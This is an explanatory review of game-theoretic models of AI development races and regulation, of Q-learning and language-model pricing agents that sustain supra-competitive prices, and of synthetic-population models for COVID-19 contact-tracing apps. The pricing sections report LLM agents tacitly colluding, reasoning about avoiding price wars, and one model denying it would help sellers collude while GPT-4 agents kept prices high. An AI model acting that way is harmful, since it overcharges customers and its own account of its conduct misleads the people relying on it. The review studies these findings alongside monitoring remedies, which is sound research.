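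Rewards did no such damage, but they were usually weaker. A safe developer who accepts help without giving any outpaces the rewarders, so rewarders stay rare. They reduced unsafe work more than punishers did only when they gave up a lot of their own speed and sped up their rivals by even more. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk of a technology is unknown, and sanctions where developers can tell early that it is high, as with new aircraft. The case for rewards depends on the innovation zone, and therefore on how much value the model assigns to finishing sooner.

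Another option is to sanction only developers who have broken a voluntary promise to be safe. Han reports that this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone and avoided over-regulation at low risk, presumably because developers who had little reason to fear a disaster could decline to make the promise. A real scheme would have to give the riskiest developers a reason to make it.

### Developers with unequal connections

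In the basic model, every developer competes with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers on networks, where each races against its neighbours and imitates them. On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results hardly differed from those of the basic model. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few, unsafe development became less common across most of the dilemma zone. Hubs were the most inclined to develop safely when the prize was near.

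In these simulations, a developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so hubs can earn far more than others, and their neighbours copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the safety benefit almost disappeared, so the results don't show that inequality as such makes an industry safer.

They also made the best-connected developers, or hubs, always act safely. In fast races, converting a few hubs sharply reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone and slowed innovation much less where risk was low. In slow races, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, usually made everyone safe, even where that is a loss in the model. To use this result, a regulator would need to know which companies others imitate, and the number of markets a company competes in may be a poor guide to that.

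### How to pay a private regulator

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and every AI company must hire one. Bova and colleagues extended the race model to find out how a government should pay these regulators. In their example, a high-quality regulator catches unsafe work with probability 0.6 but costs 1 unit more to run than a low-quality one, which catches none. Companies observe the regulator's quality before they decide how to behave.

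A seemingly efficient bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught fails if companies take precautions only when their regulator is good. The good regulator then has nobody to catch, so it earns no bounty and loses 1, while the bad one breaks even. Regulators stop investing, and companies go back to unsafe work.

Bova and colleagues' "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe work. When both face the same companies, the good regulator keeps the payment and has 0.2 left after costs, while the bad one ends with nothing. If bad regulators catch nothing, the payment need only exceed the difference in costs between the two. This conclusion depends less on the size of the AI prize than the race thresholds do, because it follows from paying regulators to catch unsafe work in a system meant to prevent that work. The incentive requires a government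 that can discover what the regulator missed, but low-quality regulators exist because unsafe work is hard to detect.

### Users, regulators and the press

Models of a race between developers leave out the users. In another family of models, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) assigns payoffs to these choices. Adoption gives the developer 4 and the regulator 4 (through taxes, for instance). A safe product gives the user 4 but lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer 1.5. In one version, an unsafe product is still worth 0.8 to the user.

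If users adopt regardless, the regulator collects its 4 either way and saves money by being lenient. The developer then earns 4 from an unsafe product and 3.5 from a safe one, so users get a product worth 0.8 instead of one worth 4.

Under what Buscemi and colleagues call conditional trust, users adopt only when they know that the regulator enforces the rules, so a lenient regulator gets nothing. If enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5, a strict regulator gets 3.5 when the developer is safe. The developer prefers to be safe because it gets 3.5 from a safe product and would keep only 2.5 after a fine. The regulator therefore has reason to enforce the rules, the developer to follow them, and users to adopt. If enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff by 5, a strict regulator loses 1 even when the developer is safe, so it becomes lenient and users don't adopt.

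Users need to learn somehow what regulators do. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators, who can pay for an investigation or guess. When users follow their advice, investigating pays if

$$p_w\,(b_I + c_w) > c_I$$

where $p_w$ is the chance that a guess is wrong, $b_I$ the reputation gained from a correct recommendation, $c_w$ the reputation lost through a wrong one and $c_I$ the cost of investigating. If guesses are wrong half the time and an investigation costs 5, the reputation at stake has to exceed 10. Reliable reporting on developers can replace formal regulation in this model, since users shun unsafe products and regulators stop bothering to enforce. Reporting on regulators has the opposite effect and keeps enforcement worthwhile.

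Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model trust as building up over repeated interactions. One type of user checks the developer every round until it has behaved well several times in a row, and only occasionally after that. The model settles into one of three states: unsafe systems with no adoption, unsafe systems with wide adoption, or safe systems with wide adoption. Reaching the safe state requires penalties larger than the extra cost of safety, and checking costs low enough that users keep doing some checks. Once all developers are safe, users who never check do slightly better than those who do, and as they become more common, unsafe developers can return.

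### Language models in the roles

Buscemi and colleagues also gave the three roles to language models. In each game, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three roles, for one round or ten. The researchers chose a game that was unlikely to appear in the training data, since models may repeat the textbook answer to a famous game. Their table of settings lists the number of rounds but not how often they repeated each game, so a reader cannot judge how much of any difference is noise.

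In single rounds, the most common outcomes compared with the theory roughly as follows:

| Users' trust | Cost of enforcement | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 0.5 | Adoption, unsafe product, lenient regulator | Mostly no adoption; regulators often strict | Close to GPT-4o |
| Unconditional | 5 | As above | As above | Adoption, safe product, strict regulator |
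| Conditional | 0.5 | Adoption, safe product, strict regulator | As in theory | No adoption, unsafe product, lenient regulator |
| Conditional | 5 | No adoption, unsafe product, lenient regulator | Adoption and compliance more common | As in theory |

Conditional trust, the reform that the theory favours when enforcement costs are low, improved outcomes with GPT-4o but worsened them with Mistral Large. Over ten rounds, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while those played by Mistral Large became less cooperative at first and then recovered. When the researchers gave one player a short persona, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, games with either model mostly ended with no adoption, an unsafe product and a lenient regulator, even though enforcement costs were low.

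Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs with attitudes absorbed from their training data, such as public mistrust of AI companies. The prompts may also have confused the models. The prompt that Balabanova and colleagues printed for their four-player version lists 16 outcomes with four payoffs each and allows the model to output only its choice. It describes a developer who "develops quickly" or is cautious and a user who "rejects" or "adopts" new systems, then gives each player Option A and Option B. Judging by the payoffs, Option A means caution for the developer and adoption for the user, the reverse of the order in the description. A model that matched the options to the description by order would therefore have picked the opposite of the strategy it had selected.

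When commentators watched developers, GPT-4o and Mistral Large mostly produced safe developers and lenient regulators, as the theory predicts. Regulators still mostly failed to enforce the rules when commentators watched them instead, which the theory does not predict. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well handle the payoffs better. Better arithmetic would bring the results closer to the theory, but it would not make them better evidence of how actual regulators behave.

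### Real developers and real people

These models can show that a conclusion follows from stated conditions. For example, if regulators earn money only from catching violations, and companies behave well when watched, then effective monitoring leaves regulators with no income and undermines the bounty scheme. Such a result can expose a flaw in a proposal before anyone spends money on it. For the race thresholds, it is hard to know whether the conditions hold, because none of these papers measures the speed advantage, the disaster risk or the prize for an actual AI company. The estimates affect the policy: with a speed advantage of 1.5, a regulator who puts the risk at 0.2 should leave developers alone, while one who puts it at 0.5 should step in. Companies' records might show how much time safety testing takes, but the probability of a disaster that has never happened is much harder to estimate.

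In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play the game, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. These values fall below, between and above the basic model's thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78.

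The basic model suggests that play would be mostly unsafe at 60% and mostly safe at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The experiment only partly tests the thresholds, because participants played a short race against one opponent and had no population of developers to imitate.

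Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most robust pattern was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this finding was less certain. When both players had just chosen safe development, the effect of race position was statistically significant if the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not if it excluded those moves (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the findings.

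They also built a new evolutionary model with two kinds of player who copy their opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. It reproduced the rough pattern across the three risk levels. But they calibrated the strength of imitation and the rate of random switching to the same data, so the match does not validate the model. The best fit had weak imitation and frequent random switching, so these players followed success much less reliably than the developers in the basic model. Researchers who study real AI companies would want to know whether those companies also follow success this unreliably, and in particular whether a laboratory cuts corners after seeing a rival do so.

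## Pricing algorithms in simulated markets, and what happened in real ones

In the race models, developers copied whoever was earning more. Pricing software can instead learn from its own firm's sales. Firms already use such software, so researchers can compare the simulated markets with real ones, which they could not do with the race models. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015.

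Pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use them. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, such as a deal struck at a meeting. It usually does not cover what economists call tacit collusion, in which each firm keeps its price up only because it expects rivals to retaliate against a cut. Authorities have tolerated this gap partly because they thought people would find it very hard to collude without talking, but it might be easier for software.

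### The temptation to undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a market in which two firms sell similar products and set their prices simultaneously, round after round. Each unit costs 1 to make. At prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

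and the formula for firm 2 is the same with the prices swapped. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per round:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.660 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

The first row is the competitive outcome (the Nash equilibrium of a single round), where neither firm can earn more in that round by changing its own price. In the second row, both firms charge what a monopolist that owned both would charge. Either firm could then gain 7.4 in one round by cutting its price to 1.66, as in the third row.

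If the firms met only once, both would cut their prices. When they meet repeatedly, a cut can cost a firm more than it brings in. If the rival responded by charging 1.473 for ever, the firm that cut its price would earn 11.5 less in every later round than if prices had stayed high. Calvano and colleagues note that such a threat could sustain monopoly prices as long as firms value the next round's profit at more than about 40% of the current round's.

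### How a Q-learning seller learns

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set the prices. Q-learning is a method of trial and error in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. Here the actions are 15 possible prices, and the situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous round. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing the best price from then on. After each round, the program updates only the entry it has just used:

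$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned and $s'$ is the new situation. The discount factor $\delta$, set at 0.95, determines how much future profits count, and the learning rate $\alpha$, 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how far new experience shifts the old estimate. Suppose an entry stands at 600, the round brings a profit of 30, and the best entry for the new situation is 620. The bracketed term is then 30 + 0.95 × 620 = 619, and the entry rises to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × 619, or about 603.

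If a program always charged the price with the highest entry, it might never find a better one, so it sometimes picks a price at random. In round $t$ of the main experiment, each program does this with probability $e^{-0.000004t}$, which is 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. The programs have no access to the demand formula, exchange no messages and have no instruction to cooperate.

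Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs. A run ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

### High prices, and what happens after a cut

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the firms' average profit at the end, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. If the firms in the table above earned 27.2 each, the index would be (27.2 − 22.3) / (33.8 − 22.3), or 43%. Zero means competition and 100% means that the firms do as well as a monopolist.

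With two firms, the average was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% when Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. It fell as they added firms, but not to zero:

| Firms | Profit gain | Entries in each program's table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 3,375 |
| 3 | 64% | about 50,000 |
| 4 | 56% | over 750,000 |

Part of the fall occurs because the programs had larger tables to fill but did no extra exploration. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, three firms reached nearly 75%. In early laboratory experiments with human sellers, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. In some later experiments, though, groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs.

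Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to deter price cuts, since high profits alone don't show this. In the finished runs, they forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, then let both follow what they had learned. Where both had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the undercutting program's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

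After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less in the next round before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as part of a punishment, but would be unlikely if the system were simply returning to its stable prices.

### Collusion or poor learning?

These programs learn very slowly. At mid-range settings, a run took 850,000 rounds on average, which is about eight years if firms change prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examined whether such results amount to a practical cartel risk. The journal version concludes that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, a profit 100 rounds away is worth 0.6% of the same profit today, so a firm that really discounted at this rate would have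 no reason to wait for round 850,000.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete and that firms could train their programs in a simulator first. When they tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though to a somewhat lower level. Bichler and colleagues cite a study by Eschenbaum and others in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market.

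Another objection is that high prices may come from the update rule. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned. In their simple market, the first kind could bring prices close to the monopoly level, while the second could make them competitive. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, reports this contrast for programs that give future profits no weight. The prospect of later punishment cannot deter such programs from undercutting, so their high prices must come from a failure to learn. For example, a program might try a low price in a round when its rival also charges a low price, record a poor profit and avoid that price from then on. A program that calculated the alternatives would detect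 a profitable chance to undercut as soon as one arose.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that this kind of failure can last. Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero and the firms happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. Only that price then has a positive entry, so the firms keep charging it and never learn that undercutting pays. The proof shows that this happens with positive probability, not that it happens often, and the same mechanism can just as well keep firms at the competitive price. The paper uses a distinction from earlier literature between "genuine" collusion, which rests on rewards and punishments, and "spurious" collusion, in which the programs have merely missed a profitable price cut.

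By this standard, much of what Calvano and colleagues found looks genuine. In about half the runs of their main experiment, each program's behaviour was the best response to the other's, and on average the programs lost only 0.2% of their profits by responding imperfectly. Little of the profit gain remained when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible. Making the programs short-sighted had a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16%, and about 12 points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one.

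Bichler and colleagues point out that nobody has shown Q-learning to be widespread in pricing, so it is not necessarily a good guide to commercial software. They tested bandit algorithms, which track how well each price has performed and need far less data. Most of these converged to competitive prices. The exception was UCB, which tries prices whose value is still uncertain. It kept prices high only when all sellers used the same version. Mixing algorithms quickly restored competition, and the effect also shrank with more than three sellers. Bandit algorithms do not base their prices on a rival's last move, so they cannot learn the punishments that sustained high prices among the Q-learners. Their competitive results are therefore reassuring only about firms that use this type of software.

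A high price caused by a mistake is likely to end sooner than one sustained by collusion, though customers are equally affected while it lasts. A firm that has overlooked a profitable price cut gains by switching to better software, while a firm whose rival would punish the cut does not.

### Language models set the prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer removed the long training period in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026). They put two agents based on GPT-4 into the market Calvano and colleagues used, for 300 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands. In each round, an agent received its production cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 rounds of past results, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It then wrote new ones and set a price. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the rival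 was a computer.

The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher under the first prompt, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits came close to a monopolist's. Under the second, firms earned an average of 28.6 in the last 50 rounds, a profit gain of 55%.

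Prompt wording affects many other simulations too, but here it has legal significance because neither instruction would look suspicious to a regulator. Agents given the first prompt answered yes all 20 times the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more, so the prompt did not work by withholding that fact.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues read the agents' plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and the first prompt produced more of them. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer, so the researchers also tested whether changing the text changed prices. They reset the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than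 in the original runs. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights may also have affected prices, but that could hardly explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions.

Concern about price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, though a shift of 0.039 is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. There is also less evidence of punishment than for the Q-learners. Fish and colleagues ran a regression on the prices the agents had chosen, rather than forcing a price cut and observing the response. Under the first prompt, a rival's price that was 0.10 lower was associated with an agent's price about 0.01 lower in the next round. The response was weaker under the second prompt.

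Instructing agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should, in theory, weaken any threat of future punishment. When Fish and colleagues added this instruction to a version of the second prompt, the average price barely changed (1.685 against 1.689), and the agents were more likely to discuss price wars in their plans. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future at all, even as less important, may have led the model to focus on it.

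### Newer and more varied models

Prices stayed high with a newer generation of model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. Average profits were 27.2, which is the 43% in the worked example above.

Results for other models vary widely. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt, while the average price with the second was below that level.

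Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT had no gain because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. The profit-gain index is therefore an imperfect measure of harm, since a market can score zero either because prices are competitive or because they are so high that they hurt sellers too.

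Mixing models did not reliably help customers in Lee's markets. When two sellers used one model and two used another, the market was sometimes more collusive than the single-model markets and sometimes less. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The two studies of mixing disagree partly because they tested different kinds of software. Bichler and colleagues mixed algorithms that each search for the most profitable price, whereas Lee mixed models that already tended to price differently. Gemini tended to open with the highest price, and its rivals settled a few cents below it and earned more of the profit.

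### German petrol stations

Assad and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing software. According to Lee's summary, margins rose in local markets with two competing firms after both adopted it, but not when only one did.

If the software had raised margins merely by forecasting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too. The increase after both stations adopted it suggests that margins rose because of how their prices responded to each other, which also drives the high prices in the simulations. The petrol study therefore supports the concern that pricing software can weaken competition when competing sellers use it, and makes the simulations harder to dismiss as a laboratory curiosity.

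Assad and colleagues could not observe the stations' algorithms, so their result does not show that the software learned to punish price cuts. Several kinds of algorithm would fit the result. The programs might have learned by trial and error, as Q-learning does, or they might have followed a rule written by a person, such as matching the rival's price within minutes. If a station knows that its rival will match any cut at once, it has little to gain from cutting. Brown and MacKay (2023), whom Lee also cites, found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others, so speed may raise prices even if no program learns to collude. The programs could also have been stuck at high prices in the way Chica and colleagues describe.

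The petrol result also matches Calvano and colleagues' experiment less closely than it first appears. They tested learning programs only against each other, not against a human manager, so their results did not predict that margins would stay unchanged when a single station adopted a pricing algorithm. Language models also produce high prices in a simulation, but that alone does not explain the petrol result.

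According to Lee, Musolff (2022) found patterns in sellers' repricing on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) lists work by Calder-Wang and Kim on American rental housing among the evidence that algorithms can raise prices in practice. It also uses their model of rental demand, calibrated to that market, as a more realistic setting for its simulations. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. To tell apart the possible causes of these patterns, researchers would need the pricing programs, or at least records detailed enough to show how each one responded to a rival's price cut.

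### Remedies tested in simulation

Garra tried three remedies on the DeepSeek agents. One was a warning in the prompt that the market was being monitored. Another was a penalty that reduced the profit reported to each agent:

$$\text{reported profit} = \text{actual profit} - \phi X$$

Here $X$ is the firm's accumulated overcharge above the competitive price, and $\phi$ is the probability of detection, which rises with the market's average price. The agents saw the lower profit but not the formula. In the last version, a third seller joined the market and set its prices at random around the old competitive level.

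Garra's index resembles the profit gain but uses prices, so zero is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. The averages, from seven runs per condition, were:

| Remedy | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The penalty worked better than the warning, and adding a third seller had the largest effect. But an extra competitor lowers prices even where nobody colludes. Garra therefore used a lower competitive price as the benchmark in the last row, and prices fell below even that, perhaps further than a regulator would want. The penalty would be harder to apply in a real market, because Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly from the demand formula, while an authority would have to estimate it from incomplete data on costs and customers.

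Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, also found that penalties work better than instructions. In their simulated market, two firms choose how much to produce of several goods, and they can collude by dividing the goods between them. Without any controls, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably improve this. A separate program that monitored market results and imposed sanctions under published rules reduced severe collusion to 5.6%. This result is firmer than Garra's because each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of language models. However, the sanctions depended on recognizing collusion from market outcomes, and firms in real markets may specialize for innocent reasons.

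### What regulators and legislators have done

Authorities were discussing algorithmic collusion before the best-known simulations of it appeared. The US Federal Trade Commission discussed it at hearings in November 2018, and the Canadian and British competition authorities published papers on it the same year. US senators introduced a bill against algorithmic price fixing in 2024. Bichler and colleagues note that by 2026 some states had started to regulate pricing algorithms, especially those that competitors use jointly.

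Joint use of a pricing algorithm is easier for the law to address, because a shared supplier or shared data connects the firms. A rule against joint use would not cover two petrol stations that bought different programs, exchanged no information and still ended up with higher margins.

Enforcers have put pressure on firms to understand their own software. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which the US Justice Department official then in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The remark concerns what counts as a serious compliance programme and does not make tacit collusion illegal. Even a conscientious seller could struggle to meet this standard. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiments.

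Any future rule would also have to specify which firm to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that followed it. A penalty for whoever raised prices first would have missed the firms that profited most.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities use computational experiments as evidence. An agency that suspects collusion could demand a firm's pricing program, run it in a replica of the market, force a price cut and observe the response, which it could not do with a human manager. Because they also found that coordination is specific to each pair of programs, the agency would need the rivals' programs as well. For language-model agents, it would also need the exact model version, the full prompt and the notes the agent had written for itself, which may no longer exist if the firm overwrites them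 every round.

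## Simulated populations built from data: contact-tracing apps and self-driving fleets

The pricing experiments represented customers with a formula that used invented numbers. To study how a technology would affect a particular country or city, researchers often build a synthetic population, which is a set of imaginary people or journeys whose totals match official statistics for that place. They did this for contact-tracing apps early in the COVID-19 pandemic and for shared self-driving cars in 2015. There is now evidence about how people behave with both technologies, though much more of it is about the apps.

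### Building a synthetic population

A census office publishes totals, such as the number of people in each age group, but it rarely publishes how every trait combines with every other. Surveys record the combinations for far fewer people. A standard way to merge the two is iterative proportional fitting. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 300 are over 65 and 400 live alone, and the census does not give the number who are both. A survey of 100 of them found the following:

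| | Lives alone | Lives with others |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 15 | 10 |
| 65 or under | 20 | 55 |

The program scales each row to match the census total for that age group. That leaves 367 people living alone instead of 400, so the program then scales the columns. This makes the row totals slightly wrong again, so the program repeats both steps until all the totals fit. It ends up with about 191 people over 65 who live alone, and creates that many agents of this type. The totals come from the census, but the link between age and living alone comes entirely from 100 survey answers.

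The agents then need homes and places to go. Hinch, Probert and colleagues (2021), in *OpenABM-Covid19*, describe how an Oxford-led team did this for an epidemic. Their default population is a million people with the age structure of the UK census. Household survey data determine who lives with whom, so that older people tend to live together and young children live with younger adults. Each agent then belongs to three contact networks:

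- The household network links the same people every day.
- The occupation network represents a workplace, a school or, for older people, a regular social circle. An agent meets a different sample of this circle each day.
- The random network stands for buses, shops and parties, and the program rebuilds it daily. A few agents draw very many contacts, which makes super-spreading possible.

The average number of contacts at each age matches a survey of whom people meet in a day.

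The last step was to calibrate the model to England's first wave. Hinch and colleagues set the infectiousness of the virus so that deaths doubled every 3.5 days. They then fitted two other numbers together: the share of people infected when lockdown began (1.55%) and the share of daily contacts that continued under lockdown (a third). With these settings, deaths peaked within a few days of the real date. The model also tracked the number of hospital patients, which is better evidence because the team had not fitted it to hospital data. Infected agents passed the virus to about 25% of their household members, compared with 21 to 28% in German, American and Dutch studies. These results support the model's account of how the virus spread, but they don't show how people would respond to an app, because England had no national app during the first wave.

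### The tracing app and the 60% figure

A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth signals to record which other users' phones have been nearby. When a user reports an infection, the app warns those contacts at once. Speed mattered because about half of all transmissions happened before the infected person had symptoms, and human tracers were often too slow.

Hinch, Probert and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App*, used an early version of the model to advise NHSX, the technology unit of Britain's National Health Service. Their baseline assumed that 80% of people with symptoms isolated along with their households, whether or not they had the app. Every user who received a warning also isolated, but 2% of them gave up each day, so about three-quarters would still be isolating after two weeks. The baseline also assumed that phones registered 80% of contacts,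 that people over 70 continued to stay at home, and that everyone else went back to mixing as they had before the lockdown.

Under these assumptions, the app suppressed the epidemic if 80% of smartphone owners, or 56% of the population, used it. Warning only direct contacts worked if the epidemic grew fairly slowly. Quarantining those contacts' households as well worked even if it grew fast, but only halved the number of people confined compared with a lockdown. Waiting for a positive test before warning anyone led to more infections and deaths than warning people immediately and releasing them if the test was negative, even when results took just 24 hours.

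Simulated deaths fell roughly in a straight line as uptake of the app rose, so even low uptake helped. The share of contacts covered falls faster than uptake, because the app can register a contact only if both people have it. If users and non-users mix at random, 56% uptake covers 31% of contacts and 28% uptake covers only 8%. But the size of an epidemic also responds non-linearly to transmission, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Low uptake also delayed a second lockdown, though it did not prevent one.

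This part of the result got lost in press coverage. Oxford University's *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020) announced that the app could stop the epidemic if around half the population used it alongside other measures. The press then treated 60% as the minimum for the app to work at all. Quartz's *Global contact tracing app downloads lag behind effective levels* noted that many media reports cited this figure, although researchers had found no such threshold. In August, Linux Foundation Public Health (2020) was still trying to correct the mistake, quoting a spokeswoman for the Oxford team who had told MIT Technology Review that the app "starts to have a protective effect" at "much lower levels". The misreading is understandable, since the report to NHSX also warned that low use would bring a resurgence and another lockdown.

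In *Modeling the effect of exposure notification and non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, Abueg, Hinch and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at low uptake. They rebuilt the simulated population to match the demographics and occupations of three counties in Washington State, and calibrated the model with local epidemic data and Google's records of people's movements. With 15% of people using an app, simulated infections fell by 4 to 12%, depending on the county and averaging method. With 75%, they fell by 56 to 81%. The researchers described these results as an exploration of possible outcomes, not a prediction.

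Other parts of the health system also limit what an app can do. Using a separate model, Almagor and Picascia (*Exploring the effectiveness of a COVID-19 contact tracing app*, 2020) found that an app helped substantially only if there was enough testing capacity or if people with symptoms got tested first.

### Agents with needs and values

A constant 2% daily drop-out rate is a crude description of two weeks in quarantine. *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic* (Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues, 2020) criticised standard epidemic models for treating people as "passive containers of the virus". In the paper's example, an epidemiologist might represent a school closure as fewer contacts, but parents who have to work may leave their children with grandparents or take turns looking after one another's, and the virus could then spread in more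 places than before. A modeller can adjust the contact rate to allow for this, but only after thinking of it, and readers can't tell from the adjusted rate why it changed.

In their own model, ASSOCC, agents act on values and motives. They differ in how they rank values such as preserving the community, but all share the motives to achieve something, be with others, be independent and avoid unfamiliar situations. Each agent weighs these values and motives against what its surroundings make possible. An agent in quarantine might therefore visit its family because it had been alone too long, and would become more likely to do so as time passed.

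When the ASSOCC group simulated a tracing app, it found less benefit than the Oxford team had. Psychology may not explain the difference, because the models also differ in their populations and contact networks. Agents with more detailed psychology also need more data. A contact survey can supply the number of people a 40-year-old meets in a day, but no comparable source records how lonely people must be before they break quarantine. Dignum and colleagues intended ASSOCC to expose the dilemmas between health, the economy and social life rather than to deliver a single solution, which makes it hard to evaluate the model against case counts.

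### What the NHS app did

The NHS COVID-19 app launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) put regular use at 28% of the population, half the level in the Oxford baseline. They estimated the app's effect up to the end of December in two ways.

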